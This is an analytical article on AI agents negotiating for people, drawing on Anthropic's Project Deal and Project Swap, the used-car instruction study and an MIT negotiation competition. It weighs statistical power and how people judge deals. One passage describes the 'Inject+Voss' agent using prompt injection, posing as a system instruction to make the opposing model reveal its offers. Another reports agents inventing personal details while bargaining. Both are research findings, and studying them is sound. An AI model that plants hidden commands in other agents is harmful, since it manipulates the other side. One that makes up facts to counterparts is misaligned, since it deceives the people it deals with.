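The regression may overstate how much better Opus was at haggling, because it includes only completed deals and the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities. An Opus seller, for example, might have found a more eager buyer instead of bargaining harder with the same one. The user would benefit either way, but only harder bargaining comes at the other party's expense.

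The market was also gentler in some respects than many real ones. The traders were colleagues who would soon meet to exchange the goods, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. Companies that use agents to make a profit might take more from a weak opponent.

dgallitelli also points out that Anthropic did not register its analysis plan in advance and has not released the data, so outsiders can't check whether other reasonable analyses would give the same answer. The direction of the result is credible all the same, since Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models did better as both buyer and seller.

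### Some mistakes only the owner could recognize

When people met to exchange their goods, one employee received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had inferred his tastes but had no information about his possessions. A stronger model would not have helped, because the deal was made in the real market, where his agent already ran on Opus.

The lamp seller couldn't judge a price of $50 without knowing the buyer's limit, but the snowboard's new owner could see at once, without knowing anything about the other side, that the purchase was pointless at any price. He could have prevented it with one sentence if the agent had asked him. Measures of bargaining strength miss this kind of error because they count the snowboard as a completed deal, and as a good one if the price was low.

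Other purchases look foolish to anyone who hasn't seen the instructions. An employee named Mikaela told her agent it could buy one thing under $5 as a gift for itself, and it bought the ping-pong balls for $3. The purchase followed her instructions, so she had no reason to call it a waste of money.

An agent can also get the terms right but say false things while negotiating, so a person could know every term of a deal without knowing what their agent had said about their life. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. During a long discussion of the offer, another employee's agent claimed to have been busy moving into a new home and mentioned a remarkable chair there. Anthropic says these details were made up and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. The two employees carried out the arrangement.

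Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well agents identify what people want. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books to try to get everyone one they would enjoy.

Each person also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the agent's. For any two of the books, the agent agreed with its user about which was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent would still often have preferred the wrong book.

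According to Anthropic, the book market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their users, and less because of how they traded. The researchers also reran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model affected how well agents negotiated more than the instructions did. But a better negotiator that misjudges its user's taste will get an unwanted book on good terms. In such a market, a person may be unhappy with the result because their agent was poorly briefed, even if the other side had a stronger agent.

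### People rated both models' deals almost the same

In Project Deal, people rated the fairness of deals on a scale where the midpoint, 4, meant that a deal was unfair to neither side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, so the typical deal seemed fair to people whichever model made it.

Participants also rated their satisfaction with deals on a seven-point scale. Anthropic again compared each person's ratings across models and found that they were 0.217 points higher with Opus. We would expect higher ratings with Opus if people had noticed some of the difference, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the model had no effect on satisfaction (p = 0.378).

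People had more information than most users of an agent would, because they saw the results of all four markets. The owner of the folding bike, for example, could have compared the $65 it sold for in one market with the $38 it sold for in another. But only 161 of the 575 items on offer sold more than once. For the rest, people had to rely on their own sense of what the item was worth.

Participants ranked their four bundles of trades, one from each market. This came closest to testing whether people could tell a better set of deals from a worse one. The useful answers came from 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

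If people had been equally likely to prefer either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345), so Anthropic could not conclude that people preferred the stronger model's results. The 11 who preferred the weaker model's results were not necessarily mistaken, because the bundles contained different things. Someone might sensibly choose the one with a book they had long wanted, even if the agent had paid $3 too much for it.

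People generally liked the service. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for an agent like this. That figure doesn't measure how they felt about the weaker model, because Opus had represented everyone in at least two of the four markets.

Some descriptions of these results make stronger claims than others. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* says in its headline that "the losers don't even notice", and in its text that people with weaker agents had no idea they were losing out. dgallitelli goes further and writes that the disadvantaged party "cannot tell". Anthropic calls the inequality "imperceptible" at one point, but elsewhere says more cautiously that people with Haiku "didn't seem to notice", and that it did not design the experiment to study the question in depth.

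The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The survey found no reliable difference in how people rated the two models' deals, but Anthropic reports no results from asking people whether the other side had a better agent. The "losers" in the headline also had no real losses, because every agent in the real market ran on Opus. Nobody had to sell a bike for $38, and nobody received a smaller gift card because Haiku had overpaid.

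## Does that result show that people cannot tell good deals from bad ones?

No. Project Deal's survey found no reliable difference between people's ratings of the strong agent's deals and the weak agent's, but there may have been one. Only 28 people could rank one model's results against the other's, too few to detect any but a lopsided preference. The ratings may also be a poor measure of whether someone noticed a loss. The survey does make it unlikely that the difference between the agents' deals was obvious to most people. People also misjudge deals they negotiate themselves, so any failure to notice may have little to do with AI.

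### Twenty-eight people could only reveal a lopsided preference

Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the other model's. Anthropic used a sign test to compare this split with a coin flip. At least 20 people had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant, because a 20 to 8 split would give a p-value of 0.036 and a 19 to 9 split would give 0.087.

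A study's *power* is its chance of getting a significant result when a real effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The table shows the power of a sign test with 28 people for different strengths of preference.

| True share of people who prefer the Opus results | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 60% | 15% |
| 67% | 38% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 76% | 79% |
| 80% | 91% |

The test has an 80% chance of detecting a preference for the stronger model's results only if about 76% of people truly have one. If two-thirds do, a study of this size will fail to detect that preference more than half the time.

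The observed share preferring the stronger model's results was 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 78%. The ranking data are therefore reasonably consistent with most people preferring the weaker model's results, but also with nearly four in five preferring the stronger model's.

Another way to weigh the result is a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the data would be under two specific hypotheses. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends it, among other methods, for studies that find no significant effect. A split of exactly 17 to 11 has an 8.0% chance of occurring if people have no preference and a 12.3% chance if two-thirds prefer Opus, so the ratio is about 1.5 in favor of the Opus hypothesis. Halsey cites a ratio of 8 as a threshold for moderately strong evidence, so 1.5 is close to no evidence either way.

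This weakness comes partly from the study's design. The study randomly assigned each person a model separately in each of the two mixed markets, so about half of the 61 people who ranked their results had the same model both times and could not compare Opus with Haiku. Giving everyone Opus in one market and Haiku in the other would have roughly doubled the useful sample, bringing it close to the 70 or so people needed to detect a two-thirds preference with 80% power.

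### Failing to find a difference is not the same as finding equality

A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the study had too few people, or answers that varied too much, to detect a real difference. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call confusing the two one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. According to Halsey, around half of research papers make this mistake.

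Anthropic's article on Project Deal gives no confidence interval for the 0.217-point lead in satisfaction ratings held by Opus, the stronger model, but the p-value of 0.378 implies a 95% interval of about −0.27 to 0.70. People may have been slightly less satisfied with Opus's deals, or more satisfied by as much as 0.7 points.

An increase of 0.7 points would be substantial. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) surveyed 319 people and found that an AI aid for people negotiating with each other raised satisfaction by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Project Deal's interval narrowly excludes an effect that large, but it easily includes an effect half that size.

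Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to show that two sets of ratings are practically the same. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the method for psychologists. Researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, preferably before seeing the data, and test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The data do so if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the ratings falls entirely within those limits. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

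Tomek and colleagues illustrate the method with heart rates, treating a difference of up to three beats per minute as unimportant. In one example with few measurements, the two groups do not differ significantly, but the data can't rule out a gap of more than three beats, so the result is inconclusive. In another with many measurements, the difference is again non-significant, but the data do rule out such a gap, which supports a claim that the groups are practically the same.

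For a rating scale, researchers could set the limit at the smallest change that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with lower back pain, who mark its intensity on a 100-millimeter line. They say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" when their rating changes by about 9 millimeters. The same fraction of a seven-point scale would be about half a point.

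With a limit of half a point, Project Deal's satisfaction ratings would fail the equivalence test, because their 90% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.62. Given how much the ratings vary, the estimated gap would have to be within about 0.1 points of zero to pass. The half-point limit is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how large a gap in satisfaction must be before a user would say that one agent did slightly better than another.

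### The fairness scale may hide losses

The fairness ratings look like the best evidence that people saw no difference, because the averages were almost identical. Anthropic's article reports a slightly higher average for Haiku, and dgallitelli, who worked from the technical appendix, reports a slightly higher one for Opus, but the gap is about a hundredth of a point in both.

But these averages could be the same even if people noticed every loss. The scale runs from 1, "unfair to one party", to 7, "unfair to the other", and Anthropic doesn't say in its article which party is at which end. Suppose 1 means unfair to the seller and 7 means unfair to the buyer. Dana's Haiku agent sells her lamp too cheaply, and she rates the deal 3. It then pays too much for a chair, and she rates that deal 5. Her average is 4, the same as if she had thought both deals were perfectly fair.

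This would be a serious problem in Project Deal, because Haiku lost about $2.50 an item both as a seller and as a buyer. If people noticed both losses equally, their ratings of sales and purchases would move in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

If instead 1 means "unfair to me" and 7 means "unfair to the other person", both of Dana's ratings would fall below 4 and pull the average down. The matching averages would then be much better evidence that people didn't think the weaker model had treated them unfairly. Separate averages for buyers and sellers would avoid the problem under either coding.

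Even with the second coding, a fairness rating wouldn't show whether someone thought they could have done better. A seller who gets $9 for a used item worth $12 may consider the price low but not unfair, because the other side made an offer, the seller's agent accepted it, and nobody cheated.

People can also be unhappy with a deal that splits the gain evenly. Novemsky and Schweitzer gave students a version of their coin scenario in which the buyer always gained $30. On a nine-point scale, satisfaction averaged 2.77 among students who read that the seller had also gained $30 and 6.04 among those who read that the seller had gained nothing. The researchers argue that any mention of the seller's gain reminds buyers that they could have paid less.

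### People can notice a loss and still be content

A satisfaction rating doesn't show what a person knows about the deal. Someone who wants an old bike out of the garage may be delighted to get $38 for it, even if they suspect it could have sold for more. They would have been worse off with no deal, and they spent less than ten minutes briefing the agent. Their high rating is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of whether they can tell a good price from a poor one.

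A rating of a completed deal also can't reflect deals that never happened. Haiku's clearest disadvantage was closing about two fewer deals per person, but Anthropic estimated satisfaction from ratings of individual deals. Suppose Dana wants to sell a lamp and a chair. Opus sells both, while Haiku gets the same price for the lamp but doesn't sell the chair. Dana could give the lamp sale the same rating in both markets. Only the ranking of whole bundles could capture the missed chair sale, and it had just 28 useful answers.

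People also didn't know that a weaker model had made some of the trades, so they had no particular reason to look for a difference between agents. They might have noticed one if someone had told them to look.

Anthropic does not report asking people which model had represented them. After participants gave their ratings, it could have told them that a weaker model had made one of their two sets of trades and asked them which one. People who couldn't tell would be right about half the time. This would have tested directly whether people could tell the difference, regardless of how much they minded losing a few dollars.

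### The case that people really did miss the difference

There are still good reasons to take Anthropic's interpretation seriously. The loss on each item was about a fifth of the median price, and the gap in the number of deals was proportionally larger. If Haiku's two fewer deals and worse prices had looked clearly worse to people, we would expect more than 17 of 28 to rank Opus higher.

People could also compare the results of all four markets, and other research suggests that such comparisons strongly affect satisfaction. In Novemsky and Schweitzer's study at a train station, average satisfaction with the imagined $80 coin was 5.68 without a comparison, 7.31 when people read that a friend had paid $100 for a similar coin, and 4.41 when they read that the friend had paid $60.

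The effect was strongest when people had no other guide to the coin's value. In a follow-up with 202 airport passengers, some read that an expert had appraised the coin, and others read that it went unappraised because the line was too long. Without an appraisal, average satisfaction was 5.94 if the friend had paid more and 3.31 if the friend had paid less. Owners of second-hand goods often have no other guide to value either, so seeing the same item sell for more in another market should have lowered their satisfaction noticeably.

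Few participants could make such a direct comparison, though. Only 44 items sold in both mixed markets with Opus selling in one and Haiku in the other, which is no more than one or two items, on average, for each person who had both models. Otherwise, participants had to compare different sets of deals, such as buying a book and selling a lamp in one market and buying a plant and selling nothing in the other. That is much harder than comparing a price with what a friend paid for a nearly identical coin.

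The participants may not have been typical either. They work for an AI company, so they probably know more than most users about how models differ, and their failure to notice would suggest that other users would miss the difference too. But they were also volunteers rating their employer's product, and may have rated all of its deals generously.

Given the survey results, it is unlikely that more than about 78% of people preferred the stronger model's results, or that the stronger model raised satisfaction by a full point. The difference wasn't glaring, even to people who could look at both sets of results. But it is still quite possible that people are moderately able to tell them apart.

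Anthropic calls Project Deal a pilot with self-selected participants and says more research is needed to know whether inequality could develop unnoticed in an economy run by agents.

### People also misjudge the deals they negotiate themselves

dgallitelli argues that agents create a new problem, because in ordinary commerce people "generally sense when they're being outmaneuvered", while users of agents never see the negotiation. If so, the flat ratings in Project Deal would be a result of delegation. But decades of research on human negotiators suggest that people often don't sense it, even when they do all the talking.

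*Claiming a large slice of a small pie* found that negotiators tend to overestimate their share of the gain. Galinsky and colleagues found that negotiators who aim for an ideal price get better deals but are less satisfied with them.

Comparing agents by how satisfied their users are can therefore be misleading. Suppose a strong agent tells its user to hope for $75 for the lamp and sells it for $65, while a weak agent mentions only the user's $40 minimum and sells it for $50. The weak agent's user could well be more satisfied, despite getting $15 less.

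People even judge how well they did by weak evidence. In a classroom experiment by Novemsky and Schweitzer, 354 students bargained in pairs over a used truck. The experimenters then used a pretext to have one pair tell the group its price, which was $5,500 in some groups and $4,500 in others. Buyers who heard the high price were about one point more satisfied, on the sum of two 11-point ratings, than buyers who heard the low one. Sellers were more satisfied after hearing the low price. The students' own prices hadn't changed, and one pair's price is a poor guide to what everyone else paid.

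Novemsky and Schweitzer also cite research in which negotiators were less satisfied when the other side accepted their first offer immediately, even if they had gained more. An immediate yes suggests they should have asked for more. People who bargain for themselves get this clue, which may be useful. A user who sees only the final price doesn't know whether the buyer agreed at once or after ten rounds, so delegation could make deals harder to judge in this respect.

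Other mistakes hurt both sides. In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments on what they call the *lose-lose effect*, in which two people want the same thing on some issue, don't realize it, and agree on something worse for both. For example, an employer and a new hire might both want the job to start in June, but each assumes the other prefers September, so they compromise on July. Both may think they won a concession.

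People sometimes settle for the worse option even after realizing that their interests match. Thompson and Hrebec conclude that such agreements are widespread and leave both sides less prosperous and less satisfied. The negotiators in these experiments had met the other side and could have asked what it wanted, so being present at a negotiation is not enough to recognize a poor deal.

Language models make the same mistake. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents negotiated over several issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same outcome. They reached a deal 96.2% of the time, after an average of about six turns, and the transcripts read like competent bargaining. But they missed the shared preference in 76.6% of deals, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. A random choice from all the deals acceptable to both sides would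 have lost only 3.7 percentage points more.

Dishonesty explained little of the loss, which was 19.5% when agents disclosed their preferences honestly and 21.6% when they disclosed them strategically. That difference could be due to chance.

An agent is therefore unlikely to protect its user from lose-lose deals, and the user may not catch them either. "We agreed to meet halfway on the start date" sounds like a sensible compromise to anyone who assumes the other side wanted a different date. Human negotiators often make that assumption, so users of agents probably do too.

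These experiments give a rough baseline, but they can't show whether people judge an agent's deals better or worse than their own. A fair comparison would have people rate deals of known quality, some they negotiated themselves and some an agent negotiated for them. Users might judge an agent's deals less accurately because they miss clues from the conversation, or more accurately because they have no pride invested in the result and never had to guess the other side's limit under pressure.

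### How people react to a poor deal depends on who benefits

People can also respond differently to deals with the same terms. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people at the University of Osaka bargained over how to split 100 points, which they could exchange for money. One player proposed a split, and the other could accept it or refuse and make a counteroffer. Each person played ten rounds. A third of them played against other people, and the rest played against GPT-5.4. None had an AI agent bargaining for them.

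In 253 of its 260 opening offers, the AI proposed to keep 60 points and give the human 40. The researchers classed any offer below 50 as unfair.

Refusing 40 points could not earn a person more money, because points won in the next stage were worth only 40% of their original value. Even someone who refused and then won all 100 points would end up with the equivalent of 40. Anyone who turned down the AI's usual offer therefore gave up money or, at best, broke even.

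When the AI's earnings went to nobody, people accepted 86.0% of its unfair opening offers (111 of 129), almost the same as the 85.3% they accepted from other people. In another version, each participant's pay had a 50% chance of depending on what an AI agent had earned against somebody else, so accepting the AI's offer could earn another person money. People in this version accepted 97.6% of unfair offers (123 of 126).

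The researchers suggest that people became reluctant to refuse offers because refusing could hurt somebody else. Self-interest doesn't explain the change. People's own points counted only half the time in the second version, so they stood to lose less by refusing than before.

The evidence is weaker than the number of offers suggests, because each version involved only 26 people and each of them answered several offers. A few people who refused repeatedly could account for most of the 18 refusals. The difference was still statistically significant, though less clearly so, when the researchers allowed for repeated answers from the same person. Many participants also said that the payment rule had not strongly affected their decisions.

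Everyone in this experiment could see exactly how the 100 points would be split, so those who accepted 40 knew that the split was unequal. They accepted it more readily when another person could gain. In Project Deal, the money a weak agent lost on price would have gone to a coworker. Some participants may have noticed that they had paid $3 too much and rated the deal as fair because they didn't mind a coworker having the money. One participant, Mark, had told his agent that he wanted to help coworkers explore hobbies and make things.

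People may also resent a bad deal less when a machine proposes it. Fu, Hanaki and Wang's participants reported less anger, disappointment and confusion after bargaining with the AI than with another person. If users of AI agents react the same way, their ratings could stay high even when they know they got the smaller share. But losing the same $3 might bother them more if it went to a company whose agent was built to extract it.

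## Do people know which instructions get them a better deal?

Many people don't seem to know. In a used-car experiment, people with the same goal, the same model and unlimited practice wrote instructions that won very different amounts. In a competition run by MIT researchers, many entrants entered ruthless agents, which tended to do worse than warm ones. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining in Project Deal got no clear benefit from it.

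This evidence is indirect because it shows how well instructions worked, not how well people expected them to work. But it is relevant to whether users can judge a deal. If the lamp seller told an agent to "be firm" and got $50, they would need some idea of what firmness usually achieves to know whether to blame the instruction, the agent or the buyer.

### People with the same goal got very different results

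In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write one set of instructions for an agent buying a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling one. These agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. If talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal created $4,000 of surplus.

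Each person earned a bonus equal to the average surplus won by the two agents they wrote, divided by 1,000. Someone whose buyer won $3,000 and whose seller won $1,500 would average $2,250 and earn $2.25.

Outside the laboratory, results differ partly because people want different things, such as a quick sale or no haggling. Here the researchers gave everyone the same goal, so most of the differences should come from how well people instructed their agents, or from chance.

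Participants also had more help than most users would. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in many situations, and let people simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting anything. They also showed people good and bad examples. According to Bronevetsky's notes on Imas's talk *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the bad examples only set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy and overall goals. By that standard, the buyer's brief in *The Automated but Risky Game* was poor, because it only gave a budget and asked for the lowest price.

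Even so, the agents' deals varied at least as much as those of people who bargained for themselves over the same car. The most detailed figures come second-hand from *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers and has a commercial interest in showing that instructions matter. The summary reports that 299 people instructed agents and 304 bargained for themselves, and that the variance in outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents. Variance is measured in squared units, so the spread in dollars was only about 8% larger, for example a typical distance from the average of $1,080 instead of $1,000.

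The two groups' deals differed more in where they clustered. About 35% of human deals split the surplus evenly, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals, and a sizable number of the agents' deals left the seller with almost nothing. A user who knows both sides' limits can easily recognize an even split as fair. Users have less reason to assume that a deal made by agents is close to an even split.

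### Most of the variation came from the author

Language models are partly random, so the same instructions produce a range of prices. The researchers had each agent negotiate against many others to separate luck from the quality of the instructions. A seller agent that does well against nearly every buyer probably has good instructions, while one that does well once may have been lucky.

Differences between the people who wrote the two sides' instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in outcomes. The other 27% came from chance and from how particular pairs of agents interacted.

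The researchers also tried to explain the variation using characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions. Age, gender, personality, attitude to risk, negotiation experience and similar characteristics together accounted for 16.9% of it. Most of the difference in how well people's agents did therefore came from things the researchers hadn't measured, and a person's background would be a weak guide to how good their instructions are.

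The text itself explained much more of the variation, at 63%. The researchers measured this by converting each set of instructions into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The three percentages overlap, so they can't be added together. The 63% could also be somewhat inflated, because a detailed embedding can identify who wrote the instructions, whether or not the wording it captures affected the price.

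If everyone had known which instructions worked, they would have written about equally good ones, and who wrote them would hardly have mattered. Some people clearly didn't know, or didn't try very hard to find out. The two sides shared at most $4,000, so the average bonus across all participants could not exceed $2. With so little at stake, some people may have stopped testing once a simulation went reasonably well.

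Even a keen participant could have stopped testing instructions too soon. Suppose Dana's seller gets $20,500 in a simulation. She has won $2,500 of the $4,000, so she submits her instructions. She can't tell from that result that a different opening offer would have brought in $21,500. Larrick and Wu's negotiators had a similar problem, since people rarely revise a guess that seems to have worked.

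Neither the paper's abstract nor Imas's slides mention asking participants to predict their own results. That question would have been easy to add, and it would have distinguished people who wrote poor instructions and expected to do badly from those who wrote poor instructions but thought they had done well. Only the second group would be likely to misjudge the deals that followed.

### Machine fluency and specification hazard

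The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) introduces the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it effectively pursues one's objective. People vary in this ability, and the researchers see it as a possible new source of economic inequality.

Haggling well and instructing an agent well are apparently different skills. Gender predicted results both when people bargained for themselves and when agents did it for them, but in opposite directions. eLLMo reports that among sellers, women got worse results than men in person, but women's agents got better results than men's. The agents didn't know who had written their instructions, so the difference must have come from the text. People who use their own negotiating record to predict how their agent will do could therefore guess too high or too low.

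eLLMo treats everything that the measured characteristics left unexplained, or 83% of the variation, as machine fluency. That is too much, because 27% of the variation didn't depend on the individual authors at all. It also fits poorly with the abstract, according to which people's individual types do predict their fluency.

The researchers also coined the term *specification hazard* for a risk in the relationship between a user and their agent. Economists have long studied *moral hazard*, in which someone hired to do a job can slack off unobserved. The usual remedy is to tie pay to results, as with an estate agent's commission. An AI agent doesn't work for a commission, so the user can steer it only with words.

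Imas and colleagues compare a user's instructions to a contract. Neither can cover every situation, so the agent has to fill in the gaps. The user can at least guess what a human agent wants, but a language model's training determines how it fills the gaps, and the user can't see what that training favored. Specification hazard is the risk that the agent then pursues something other than what the user meant.

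Suppose the lamp seller writes, "Get the best deal you can, but keep it friendly." The agent might give "friendly" more weight than the seller intended and accept $50 instead of asking for $65. This could happen without the agent lying or the buyer's agent being any stronger. If the seller later read the transcript, they would see a polite agent that had done what they asked, and they would have no obvious way to tell whether their instruction or a stronger opponent had caused the loss.

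Running the same instructions many times would help, because a consistently low price suggests the problem is the instructions or the model rather than one stubborn buyer. The participants in the car experiment could do this, but someone selling a single lamp usually can't.

### Many competitors bet on ruthless agents

The competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran at MIT provides the closest thing to direct evidence about what people expected. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent that exploited every weakness would do best. Vaccaro told Walsh that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. The account of what entrants assumed is an organizer's impression, not a survey result, so we can't tell from it how many were wrong or how confident they were.

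The entrants had plenty of chances to learn which instructions worked. They began in a "sandbox", where they could write several prompts and watch the resulting agents bargain over a used lamp. They then submitted an agent to bargain over a used table, a negotiation they hadn't seen in advance, and got feedback on how it did. Before the final round they had another five days in an improved sandbox, which added a rental negotiation with several terms to trade off. The organizers warned them not to tailor their prompts too closely to these practice cases. In the final, agents bargained over a chair, a rental and a job offer.

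Practice of this kind can mislead people. Someone who tests a ruthless agent against their own milder ones might see it win repeatedly, but in the tournament it would face agents written by strangers, some of which would walk away. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely left the negotiation, and it claimed little value because it closed so few deals.

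The final version of the study, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers more than 180,000 negotiations, up from about 120,000 in the 2025 version. To compare the agents, the researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy toward the other side). They also measured dominance (how assertively an agent pursued its own side's interests).

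Warm agents reached more deals in every type of negotiation. In the rental and job negotiations, they also earned more points for their own side overall, because they avoided deadlock more often. Among completed deals, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

This pattern could easily mislead a user who judges an agent by its completed deals. Suppose the lamp sale has $40 of surplus. A ruthless agent wins $26 of it but closes only half the time, so it averages $13 per attempt. A warm agent wins $20 and closes nine times out of ten, so it averages $18. A user who saw one completed deal from each would prefer the ruthless agent. If the ruthless agent failed to sell the lamp, the user might blame the buyer.

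The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so some of its apparent benefit may have come from experienced negotiators writing prompts that were both warmer and better in other ways. Warmth worked best alongside self-interest. "Therapist 2.0", one of the successful agents, was instructed to put rapport above everything else, but also to use what it learned to get every drop of value from the deal.

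Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. To choose the right style, a user would therefore need to know how badly the other side needs the deal, and users often don't know this.

### Some of the best instructions would make no sense to a human negotiator

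"Inject+Voss", one of the agents that claimed the most value, used *prompt injection*, which means hiding a command for the other model inside an ordinary message. It sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening offer to best and final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. When the opponent later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, "Inject+Voss" asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss.

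A person would probably find such a request suspicious, so someone who has only bargained with people would have no reason to expect it to work. The winning agent, "NegoMate", relied on more familiar advice. Its author told it to work out its goals, its walkaway point and the other side's likely priorities before making any offer, and to keep this reasoning secret. Human negotiators get the same advice but rarely have the time or patience to follow it every time.

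The organizers awarded prizes based on how much money agents won, how much value they created for both sides, how quickly they reached agreement and what impression they left on the other side. "Inject+Voss" ranked near the bottom eighth of all agents for the impression it left, which hurt its overall standing but might not have mattered to a user who only wanted a cheap chair.

Those impressions came mostly from other AI agents, though 259 people also bargained against the entrants' agents and rated them. In the 2025 version of the study, Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between people's ratings and agents' ratings. The agents' ratings therefore give some indication of how a human opponent would feel, but they don't show whether entrants could tell how well their own agents had done.

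### Asking for aggressive bargaining made no clear difference in Project Deal

Some Project Deal participants asked in their interviews for a particular style of bargaining. One employee, Brian, wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". After the experiment, Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and judge who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more than other sellers' items. But the aggressive sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage fell to about $1, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than other buyers, which is also consistent with no effect (p = 0.778).

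A seller who asked for aggressive bargaining and got a good price might have credited that instruction, when the asking price, which was also an instruction, probably had more to do with it. Naming a high price may have helped these sellers more than asking for toughness did, which would fit the strong effect of opening offers in simulated negotiations. But they may also have had better things to sell. The data can't separate these explanations, because nobody told the same person's agent to ask different prices for the same item in different markets.

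Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic could compare the two models using the same people, whereas each person's instructions never changed. It therefore had to compare people who gave aggressive instructions with others who gave less aggressive ones, which is much less precise.

The p-value for buyers implies a 95% confidence interval for an aggressive instruction's effect on the price they paid, from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Such an instruction could therefore have saved buyers as much as Opus did ($2.45 per item) or raised their price by more than that. The estimated effects on the chance of selling an item were similar, at 5.2 percentage points for an aggressive instruction (p = 0.43) and 6.6 for Opus, and neither was statistically significant.

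### Why the studies disagree about instructions and models

According to Imas's slides, better models made "not much of a difference" in the car experiment, while instructions made a large one. Project Deal seems to have found the opposite, and Anthropic acknowledges some tension between the two. The studies differed in many ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Used-car experiment | MIT competition | Project Deal |
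|---|---|---|---|
| What people provided | A playbook for each role | Written prompts | Answers in a short interview |
| Practice | Unlimited simulations | Sandbox and a trial round | None |
| Incentive | Bonus of a few dollars | Prizes for four kinds of performance | Their own goods and money |
| Items | One car | A chair, a rental and a job offer | More than 500 belongings |
| Models | One in the main experiment | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |

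The most important difference is probably what each study counted as an instruction. The 73% in the car experiment covers every difference between the authors' playbooks, including the opening offer, the size of each concession and when to walk away. Anthropic tested only whether someone had asked the agent to be aggressive. Two sellers could both ask for that and get very different results if only one explained what the agent should do.

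The interview also made skill matter less, because participants didn't write the prompts themselves. Someone who would have written a terrible playbook still got a competent one. This may help users who lack machine fluency, but it makes people's instructions look less important than they would be if everyone wrote their own.

The effect of instructions was also easier to detect with a single car. Every deal divided the same $4,000, so any consistent difference between the people who wrote the instructions stood out. In Project Deal, the effect of a person's instructions was hard to separate from the effect of what they owned.

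Failing to reach a deal may also have mattered less in Project Deal, because an aggressive seller who drove off one buyer could try dozens of others. In the MIT competition, an agent whose opponent walked away got nothing from that negotiation.

The comparison of models is harder to interpret because Imas's slides omit the models' names and don't show whether the researchers upgraded one side or both. If they upgraded both, neither side would have gained an advantage, and the agents might have split the surplus much as before, just as evenly matched agents in Project Deal settled on similar prices whichever model they used.

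eLLMo concludes from the 73% figure that the author of a prompt matters more than the model. That doesn't follow, because all the agents in the main experiment ran on the same model. A race between identical cars can show that drivers matter, but not that they matter more than engines. The MIT competition can't settle the question either, because all of its agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

The MIT researchers chose that model partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than the other OpenAI models they tried. It was also a weak negotiator by current standards, so its results may have depended more on good instructions than a newer model's would. Bronevetsky expects differences between users' agents to shrink as companies train models specifically to negotiate, because the agents will respond more to what a user wants and less to how the user phrases it. The differences could grow again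 if users want very different things.

Project Deal's result probably wasn't caused by agents ignoring their instructions. Rowan's agent kept up its cowboy act throughout, so Claude could follow instructions about style. Style may affect the price less than the information the agent has about its user's situation. In Liang and Xu's simulated supply contracts, telling agents which side could tolerate a delay changed the split more than changing the model did. But the MIT results on warmth don't fit this explanation well, because tone affected both whether those agents reached a deal and what they got from it.

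## Do people choose the kind of AI help that gets them the best deals?

Users can often decide how much of the bargaining to hand over to AI. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people tried three kinds of AI help, all powered by the same model. The most common preference, at 44%, was for an Advisor that suggested moves and left the decision to them. 19% preferred a Delegate that acted alone, although groups earned noticeably more only when they had access to it.

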